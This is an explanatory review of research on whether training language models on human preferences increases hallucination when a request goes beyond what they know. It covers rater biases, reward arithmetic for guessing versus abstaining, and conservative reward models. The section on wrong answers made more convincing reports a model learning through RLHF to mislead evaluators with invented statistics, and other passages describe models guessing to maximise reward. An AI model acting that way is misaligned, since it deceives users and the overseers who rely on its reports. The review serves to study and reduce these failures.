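# Does training language models on human preferences make them hallucinate more when a request goes beyond what they know?

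## What the question asks

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. They sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, that read as smoothly as true ones. Before a company releases a model as an assistant, it usually trains the model further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This training makes assistants more helpful, but some people suspect that it also makes them hallucinate more. The people judging the answers often cannot check them, and may prefer a full, confident answer to an admission of ignorance. If so, the training could push a model towards making things up, especially when a user asks for facts that the model does not have.

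### One request, four answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant, with no web search available, for a biography of Edith Garrow, an imaginary engineer of the 1930s. The text on which the model trained mentions her twice. From those mentions the model has retained that she was a civil engineer and that she worked on bridges in Scotland. It could answer in at least four ways:

- a detailed invention, with a birth date, a degree from Glasgow, three named bridges, a marriage and a date of death, all in the tone of an encyclopedia;
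- a short answer, which states that she was a civil engineer who worked on Scottish bridges, and stops;
- a hedged guess, along the lines of "I'm not certain, but she may have studied in Glasgow";
- "I don't know."

The question concerns *unfamiliar* requests, which need facts that the underlying model does not reliably hold. The term comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which gives the example of a biography of a little-known person. To measure unfamiliarity, a researcher gives the model, before any fine-tuning, a few solved examples of the task followed by the question, then scores its output. For trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sampled twelve answers and counted the wrong ones. Unfamiliarity is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the model as well as the request, so a model trained on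 a century of Scottish engineering journals might answer questions about Garrow correctly.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, list several kinds of fact that a model may not know: those too rare in the training text for it to memorize, those that arose after training ended, and those in copyrighted material that the developer could not use. Biographical facts are especially likely to be unknown because so many of them are arbitrary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a person's birthday cannot work it out from anything else.

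A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, however. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some hallucinations involve facts the model states correctly when asked for them directly but fails to apply in a harder question. Unfamiliarity scores will count some of these facts as unfamiliar, which is a reason to speak of facts a model does not *reliably* hold.

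"I don't know" is the plainest form of *abstention*, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The paper treats abstention as a spectrum, and the hedged guess about Glasgow falls in the middle as partial abstention. To count abstentions, researchers need a cutoff on that spectrum. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, uses a second model to sort the responses. Its instructions count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention, but not an answer that takes the question as written without a sufficient caveat. By that rule, the short answer about Garrow is not an abstention, although it leaves out nearly everything the user wanted.

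*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful reply to any question. It therefore scores informativeness separately. The short answer about Garrow is as truthful as "I don't know", but only the short answer tells the user anything. A training method that rewarded both truthfulness and informativeness would favor the short answer.

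### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a *base model*, a network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Most of what an assistant knows comes from this stage. A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Given the request for Garrow's biography, it may write one, or it may add more requests, as if continuing a list of school assignments.

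*Supervised fine-tuning* turns this predictor into a model that responds to requests. The developer collects example requests, pairs each with a good answer and trains the model to imitate the answers. The standard reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on their written answers to some 13,000 requests.

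Next, a *rater*, which may be a person or a model used in place of one, compares several answers to the same request and marks which are better. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per request. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score.

The usual link between scores and judgements is a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If answers A and B to the same request have scores r(A) and r(B), then

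P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores mean the rater has an even chance of picking A. If A leads by one point, the rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If raters prefer the detailed invention about Garrow to "I don't know" in three comparisons out of four, the formula scores the invention higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. The formula uses only the raters' preferences, so truth affects a score only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. The scores also have no fixed zero, since adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. A high score therefore shows that raters preferred an answer to the alternatives, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

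In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the score when the language model moves away from its supervised fine-tuned version, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for answers that resemble the ones it was trained on.

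*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the result this process would reach if it ran perfectly. Each answer's final probability is its probability under the supervised fine-tuned model, multiplied by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that the total is one. For Garrow, a lead of 1.1 points multiplies the odds of the invention against "I don't know" by 3 if β is 1, by 9 if β is 0.5, and by about 59,000 if β is 0.1. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the arithmetic shows how a moderate majority among raters can turn into near-certainty in a model. The final odds also depend on the odds the model had after supervised fine-tuning.

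Rafailov and colleagues propose *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned version. Its updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, DPO trains toward the same final model as RLHF. The details of its loss function matter mainly for confidence.

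In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) classifies RLHF as one of a family of preference methods that also includes DPO. *Preference training* refers to both, while *alignment training* also includes supervised fine-tuning.

Developers have since altered this sequence, and the "human preferences" behind a current assistant can be several steps removed from any human. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented model families, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where the training score comes from checking an answer against a known solution. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage of OLMo 3 includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one, and nobody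 compared the two texts. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that takes its rewards from an existing open reward model and uses no new human labels. Commercial developers usually repeat the stages and, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

### Hallucination and its neighbours

The invented details about Garrow are a hallucination by any definition, but definitions differ. Kalai and colleagues use the word to mean plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean output that is inconsistent with the training text or the user's input, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter called factuality.

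These definitions give different results in two cases. A model whose training ended in 2023 may state in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That is false but faithful to everything the model learned, so Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination. A model might also make up Garrow's birth year and happen to get it right, in which case the statement is true but unsupported. To cover both faults, the working definition here is that a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, or that nothing the model knows or was given supports. Most tests catch only one of the two, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures.

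Fiction doesn't count as hallucination on either reading. If the user had asked for a short story about a bridge engineer, the model would have had to invent her life. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish the two by purpose: creative invention is deliberate, while neither the designer nor the user wants a hallucination.

Several other faults look similar but have different causes. The most similar is *contradicting a supplied text*, as when the user pastes in an obituary of Garrow and the model's summary gets the year of death wrong, even though the obituary states it. Many researchers call this an intrinsic hallucination. We can learn little from it about unfamiliar requests, where no such text exists. Readers of older results can easily miss the distinction, because Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean making up information in tasks,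 such as summarization, where the answer should contain only what the input contains.

*Repeating a common misconception* is close to the opposite of Garrow's case, where there are no popular myths to repeat. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that a model gives because they are likely in its training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The training text contains a lot on the subject, most of it wrong.

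Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use *sycophancy* to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways. In one of their examples, an assistant can correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem but goes along with a user who credits the poem to Sylvia Plath. Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, restrict the term to agreement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

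Sycophancy and hallucination are harder to tell apart when a request is unfamiliar. Suppose the user adds that Garrow designed the Forth Road Bridge, and the model agrees and supplies dates. Unlike in the Donne example, the model had no right answer to abandon, so a researcher who sees only the transcript cannot easily tell whether it was deferring or guessing. Evidence about sycophancy is therefore relevant, since it shows what raters reward, but it is not enough to settle the question.

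*Lying* requires more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. It identifies a model's belief with the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. A model asked several times for Garrow's birthday may well give several dates. If it does, it has no belief about her birthday for an invented date to contradict, so the invented date is not a lie about her birthday. The date can still misrepresent how much information the model has.

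### Three claims and a baseline

"Preference training increases hallucination" can mean at least three things: that the trained model makes more false statements, that a larger share of its statements are false, or that it expresses more confidence in the false statements it makes. People confuse these meanings, but each can be true when the others are not.

Preference training could increase the number of false claims in an answer while reducing the share that are false. In a made-up example, the model's answer about Garrow contains four checkable claims before training, two of them false. After training, the answer is longer and contains twelve, four of them false. The number of false claims has doubled, but their share has dropped from a half to a third. A measure of *factual precision*, the share of checkable claims that are true, would show an improvement, even though a reader who copies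 the whole biography into a family history would have twice as many errors to find.

Refusals make the share of false answers even harder to interpret. One model might decline 90 of 100 unfamiliar requests and get five of the remaining ten wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong. The second has a lower error rate among the questions it answers, 40% against 50%, but gives eight times as many false answers. Which model looks safer can therefore depend on whether refusals are included in the denominator.

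Training can change how confident an answer sounds without changing its factual claims. If it removes "I'm not certain, but" from the guess about Glasgow and leaves the rest, the number of false claims stays the same, but the user loses the only signal that the claim needed checking. Confidence can mean the wording of an answer or the probability that the model assigns to it, and training may shift one without the other. The standard for both is *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 60% confident across a set of answers and right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet 40% of its answers are wrong, so good calibration does not imply few hallucinations. A general rise in confidence also proves little until someone looks separately at the wrong answers, because the model may have become justifiably more confident in its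 correct ones too.

Whether preference training increases hallucination depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose the base model gives false answers to 50% of unfamiliar requests, the supervised fine-tuned model to 70%, and the preference-trained model to 60%. Alignment training as a whole has then raised the rate by 10 percentage points, even though the preference training stage lowered it by 10 points.

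The supervised fine-tuned model is the right baseline for the strict question, since preference training is then the only thing that changes. But this comparison doesn't measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning itself. If fine-tuning has already taught a model to answer everything, preference training may add little hallucination.

Comparing a preference-trained model with its base model shows the effect of alignment training as a whole. But the base model is hard to test, because it may not answer at all without worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the supervised fine-tuned model and with GPT-3, which they tested both with and without such examples. The examples themselves influence the answers, since including an "I don't know" may lead the model to say it more often.

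An earlier product is the weakest of the three baselines, though the easiest to find. Successive assistants differ in size, training text, verifiable rewards and often access to web search, so a change in false statements between releases has too many possible causes to be evidence for or against preference training.

The answer also depends on which requests are tested. Most questions people ask an assistant are ones it can answer, and a model could hallucinate less on those while hallucinating more on requests that go beyond what it knows. Its average hallucination rate over ordinary use would then fall, despite the increase on unfamiliar requests.

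## What raters reward when they cannot check an answer

The case against preference training rests on the premise that raters who cannot verify an answer judge it by how confident, fluent and detailed it is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data. Researchers have good evidence that raters miss more errors when an answer sounds confident. The findings on what raters prefer support only part of the premise, since raters mark hedging down but don't seem to want displays of certainty.

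### Errors in confident prose

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how errors affect the overall quality score people give a text. They used 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Other crowdworkers marked whether it contained any of ten types of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition or the refusal of a reasonable request. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score.

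Refusals lowered raters' scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The effect of errors was probably small in large part because raters didn't notice them, though raters may also have noticed some and forgiven them. The crowdworkers agreed closely about which texts were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about which ones contained factual errors (0.64), because errors take work to find.

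The penalty for refusal is weaker evidence than it seems of how raters treat "I don't know". The requests were for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on a specification, and how-to guides. A capable model can write all of these, and the summaries and product descriptions draw on facts in the request itself, so raters had good reason to penalize a refusal. None of the requests asked for facts the model might not know, such as the life of an obscure engineer, where declining might be the best answer.

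In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers again marked errors in the resulting 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

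| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the cautious texts least accurate and the assertive ones most accurate, the reverse of what the researchers found. In assertive texts, they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, despite instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A reward based on the crowdworkers' marks would therefore favor the style with the most errors. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

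More assertive responses also tended to get higher scores. A separate group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each response was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone causes high scores, because a good answer may simply come across as assertive. The rating form asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, which made tone harder to separate from quality, since readers may find an answer persuasive because it is good.

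The hidden instructions changed the content of the texts as well as their tone. One model, given the cautious instruction and asked how to make sloe gin, wrote that it didn't know much about it and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater with no prejudice against modest wording could fairly mark that answer down.

### A penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They tested an openly available reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Each response was an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no city after it. The model gave plain phrases an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm sure it's" 0.82, and hedged ones -1.86.

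Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged phrases would mean that raters choose the plain phrase about 360 times as often as the hedged one. The judgements in the model's training data were far less lopsided. Because the model was scoring fragments instead of the full answers it had learned from, the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at the preference datasets and found hedges in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Raters were therefore biased against hedging, but they did not prefer emphatic certainty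 to plain statements. In Edith Garrow's case, this pattern would favor "She was born in 1904" over both "She may have been born in 1904" and "I am certain she was born in 1904".

These counts don't show that raters dislike hedges as such, because hedged answers may be worse answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how often language models qualify their answers, found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a rater who knew nothing else would have some reason to pick the unhedged answer. Looking for hedges would still be a poor way to find errors, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had none. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

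Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this difficulty by keeping the answer fixed. They used five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, to score pairs of responses that differed only in their opening words. One response began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other began "The answer is". If the answer is wrong, the hedged version is better because it warns the reader. All five models still tended to score the direct version higher.

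Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models worse at picking it over a wrong one, reducing their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The questions tested general knowledge and mathematics, where reward models can often recognize the right answer. Even then, a reward model may favor a wrong answer because it sounds more direct.

Fein and colleagues also reduced the penalty without retraining the reward models. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it before the model produced its score. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't have to result in a penalty for hedging.

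Reward models can also favor qualities that people value less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with human judges and finds that the models favor jargon and vague statements more strongly, although both favor agreeable answers to a similar degree. This preference for vagueness suggests that more detailed answers don't always score higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that preference data favor both long answers and answers that match the user's beliefs, and warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. For example, a developer who removed the penalty for hedging might end up with a more long-winded or agreeable model.

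There is some evidence that people value informative hedges. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's wording matched its uncertainty. They asked the model the same question repeatedly and treated a claim as uncertain if it changed between answers. They then wrote prompts that improved the match, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

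The meaning of that figure depends on what the answers were compared with. The abstract of *MetaFaith* describes the alternatives as the models' original answers, while its introduction describes them as answers to a simple request to express uncertainty. If the alternatives were unhedged, the result would suggest that people like honest hedges, but if they already contained hedges, it would show only that people prefer well-placed ones.

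Models trained with RLHF seem to hedge less. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality. But the two models differ in much more than their preference training, so Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

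### What people do with a hedge

A sensible reader relies less on a hedged answer, because the hedge is a reason to check it. Relying less on an answer is different from marking it down, but in training, raters may give an answer a lower score for a hedge even when the hedge is useful.

Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game about little-known capital cities to study when people rely on an AI's answers. Participants saw the start of an answer from an imaginary AI agent, without the city, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones about 10%, so a model doesn't have to claim certainty for people to treat its answer as certain.

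Other participants played 50 rounds in which they saw complete answers and learned after each round whether their decision was right. When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and sounded certain about its correct ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. So people can use hedges very well if they get feedback and the hedges are reliable.

A few confident errors hurt players' later decisions. In one version of the game, Marvin gave five wrong answers in an emphatic tone during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the later rounds, when Marvin's tone again matched its accuracy, they made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had started with an underconfident Marvin. Unlike these players, people who rate answers about obscure facts usually get no feedback on whether the answers are right, so they have little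 chance to learn when a model's tone is misleading.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants relied on emphatic answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

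Models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this didn't protect people, because participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues connect this with ordinary usage in the language, since a hedge is less informative where speakers hedge routinely. Training that simply added more hedges could weaken them in the same way.

More detailed warnings don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people were shown a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Showing uncertainty for individual pieces of words made people agree with the AI more overall, without making them correspondingly better at catching its errors. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead.

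### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If persuasive wording hides errors, training on raters' judgements could make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing supervised fine-tuned models with the same models after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) long, too much for most people to read in that time.

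In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The table shows how often evaluators in each setting accepted a wrong output as correct, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
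| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the higher approval rate. In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but Wen and colleagues found that the later inventions were more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

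This would be strong evidence for the premise if the training had been sound. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from bugs. During training on the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of examples the model didn't have enough text to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right.

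Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward model based on general chatbot preferences, but restored the full passages, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, so it is still unknown how persuasive a properly trained model would be. They found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often face similar limits. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention this design choice.

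The bugs make the experiment a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, in which a developer would let the model read the passage it has to answer questions about. But they also make the experiment resemble a request that goes beyond what the model knows, because the model lacked the facts it needed and the reward model couldn't check what it wrote. Under those conditions, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. However, the model had to choose one of two answers, so the experiment can't show whether training would have favored making something up over saying "I don't know".

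### When raters can see the error

The best reply to the premise is that raters do penalize errors they can see. Even the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave lower scores to texts with factual errors. Crowdworkers who had just gone through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot preferences could improve a model's accuracy by 23 percentage points once it had the relevant passage, so preferences seem to reflect accuracy when the facts are available.

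Better raters might therefore solve part of the problem, but skill alone is not enough. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced readers and computing students, and they still accepted between 48% and 70% of the wrong outputs from models trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or give them unlimited time, so we can't tell from their study how much either would help. The large gap between crowdworkers and researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study suggests that careful checking matters a great deal.

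Paying raters for accuracy may not make them more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected an AI system's suggestions showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Giving raters evidence has worked better than giving them a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI assistant that helped people check facts in cases where the assistant was not very confident. When raters saw search results and a list of evidence, but not the assistant's judgement, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the assistant had judged correctly. On cases it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 61.5% without this help and 64.0% with it, a difference too small to count as a change. Other forms of assistance helped raters when the assistant was right but misled them when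 it was wrong.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a similar fact-checking experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Some participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a control group saw only a number for how certain the AI was. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not make people rely on the AI too much, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

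Developers can also change what they ask raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters in a hurry may judge answers by superficial features. It suggests collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, or telling raters to put accuracy above fluency. It also recommends letting them answer "cannot judge". That may be the only honest rating for two rival biographies of Garrow, and it would keep a baseless preference out of the training data.

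Instructions for model raters can address confidence directly. The scoring guide in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a category for "confidently incorrect" answers, and it groups answers that identify precisely where they may be wrong with those that are correct and confident. This removes the penalty for a well-placed hedge, but a model rater can apply the guide only if it can tell when a confident answer is wrong.

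All these remedies help least with unfamiliar requests. If two biographies give Garrow different birth dates, a rater at least knows that one of them is wrong. If only one gives a date, a rater whose search finds nothing can't tell an invented date from a true one that nobody has put online. How often raters miss such inventions helps determine whether a model earns more reward by guessing or by abstaining.

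## When a reward makes guessing pay

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right if it writes that Edith Garrow studied in Glasgow. Whether training encourages it to write this depends on the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Call them c, w and a. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

pc + (1 - p)w

while an abstention always earns a. Answering therefore pays when

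p > (a - w) / (c - w)

The right-hand side is the guessing threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, name it after C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper was about recognition systems that can reject an input.

Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. If an abstention also loses 3, the threshold is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If an abstention earns 0, the threshold is 0.6. The claim about Glasgow, with a 0.3 chance of being right, would earn an average of 0.3 × 2 - 0.7 × 3 = -1.5 points, which is better than -3 but worse than 0. With the same knowledge, a model should therefore make the claim under the first reward and leave it out under the second.

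How confident a model must be for guessing to beat abstaining depends only on where a lies between w and c, so doubling all three rewards or adding ten points to each doesn't change it. A heavy penalty for errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstention carries the same penalty.

The rule also applies within a long answer. A biography contains many claims, and the model can state or omit each one. If a true claim earns 2 points, a false one loses 3 and an omission earns nothing, the model should include only claims with more than a 60% chance of being true.

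### When the rater misses errors

So far the grader has recognized every wrong answer. Now suppose that a rater catches only a fraction d of them and scores the rest as correct. The average reward for answering becomes

c - (1 - p)d(c - w)

With rewards of 2, -3 and 0, answering has a positive expected reward when (1 - p)d is below 0.4. The table shows how the threshold for p falls as the rater misses more errors. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate how real raters behave.

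| Share of wrong answers caught | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| Below 40% | Any chance, even zero |

If the rater catches 30% of errors, a model that guesses Garrow's birthday at random from 365 days would still score about half a point on average.

A harsher penalty can make up for missed errors. If the rater catches half of them, raising the penalty from 3 points to 8 brings the threshold back to 0.6. But the developer would have to know what share of errors the rater misses, which varies with the request. A rater can look up Napoleon's birthday in seconds but may never find Garrow's. A fixed set of rewards could therefore discourage guessing about famous people while encouraging it about obscure ones, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

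Hosking and colleagues' results for assertive texts suggest that raters might catch only a tenth of wrong answers. If so, guessing would always increase the expected reward unless the developer, assuming perfect checking, had set the threshold at 0.9 or higher.

In preference training, the reward model infers w and a from raters' choices, so no one sets them directly. If raters like "I don't know" less than an error they notice, a falls below w and the threshold is negative. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", even when raters catch every error.

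### Changing only the reward for abstention

Kang and colleagues tested the rule with the rewards from the worked example. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on two sets of questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the model could choose one of four answers or a fifth option to abstain. On TriviaQA, it could write an answer or "I don't know". Correct answers earned 2 points and wrong ones lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version and earned 0 in the other.

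Both models tended to answer familiar questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the model that earned 0 increasingly abstained.

Kang and colleagues explain this as a sensible blind guess. A model that can't answer a group of unfamiliar questions can still learn which kind of response gets the highest average reward across the group. On MMLU, a random choice among four options scores 0.25 × 2 - 0.75 × 3 = -1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining when an abstention scores -3 but worse when it scores 0. On TriviaQA, a blind guess is less likely to be right, but it still can't score worse than abstaining when abstentions and errors get the same penalty.

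This is good evidence that how abstention is rewarded can cause guessing, because the two versions differed only in that reward. It is also evidence that guessing can arise without human preferences, since the rewards came from checking answers against known solutions. But the model was small, the tasks were short, and each task offered a clearly marked way to abstain.

### Reward models guess too

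Most requests for long answers have no answer key, so developers rely on a reward model to score them, and its knowledge is also limited. Kang and colleagues trained several reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. For familiar questions, half the answers in the training data were correct. For unfamiliar questions, one version of the data contained only correct answers and the other only wrong ones. When tested on new unfamiliar questions, the reward models tended to give answers the same score that answers to unfamiliar questions had received in training, whether or not they were true.

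Scoring a claim too high does more harm than scoring it too low. Suppose each true fact in a biography earns 2 points and each false one loses 3. If the reward model scores Garrow's invented degree as true, the invention earns 2 points instead of losing 3, and training encourages more like it. If the reward model scores a true fact as false, the language model may learn to leave such facts out, which makes the biography shorter but not less accurate.

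Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar material. They trained it on answers written by a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, the same base model they used for the reward model. Topics unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model writing the answers, so most of the examples on those topics contained errors and had low scores. The standard reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model that had often learned facts Llama 2 had not. Its training data therefore included high scores for details the reward model had no way of judging.

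An automatic tool, FActScore, scored the training examples by splitting each answer into facts and checking each one against retrieved text. Language models were then trained to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
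| Plus reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

At every level of unfamiliarity, the model trained with conservative rewards produced at least as many true claims as the supervised model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The other model's answer described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but closer to the truth.

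Caution about unfamiliar facts may not explain the whole improvement. The conservative reward model was also trained on answers very similar to the ones it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing. This closer match could have helped by itself. FActScore provided both the training labels and the final results, so any errors it makes could have affected both.

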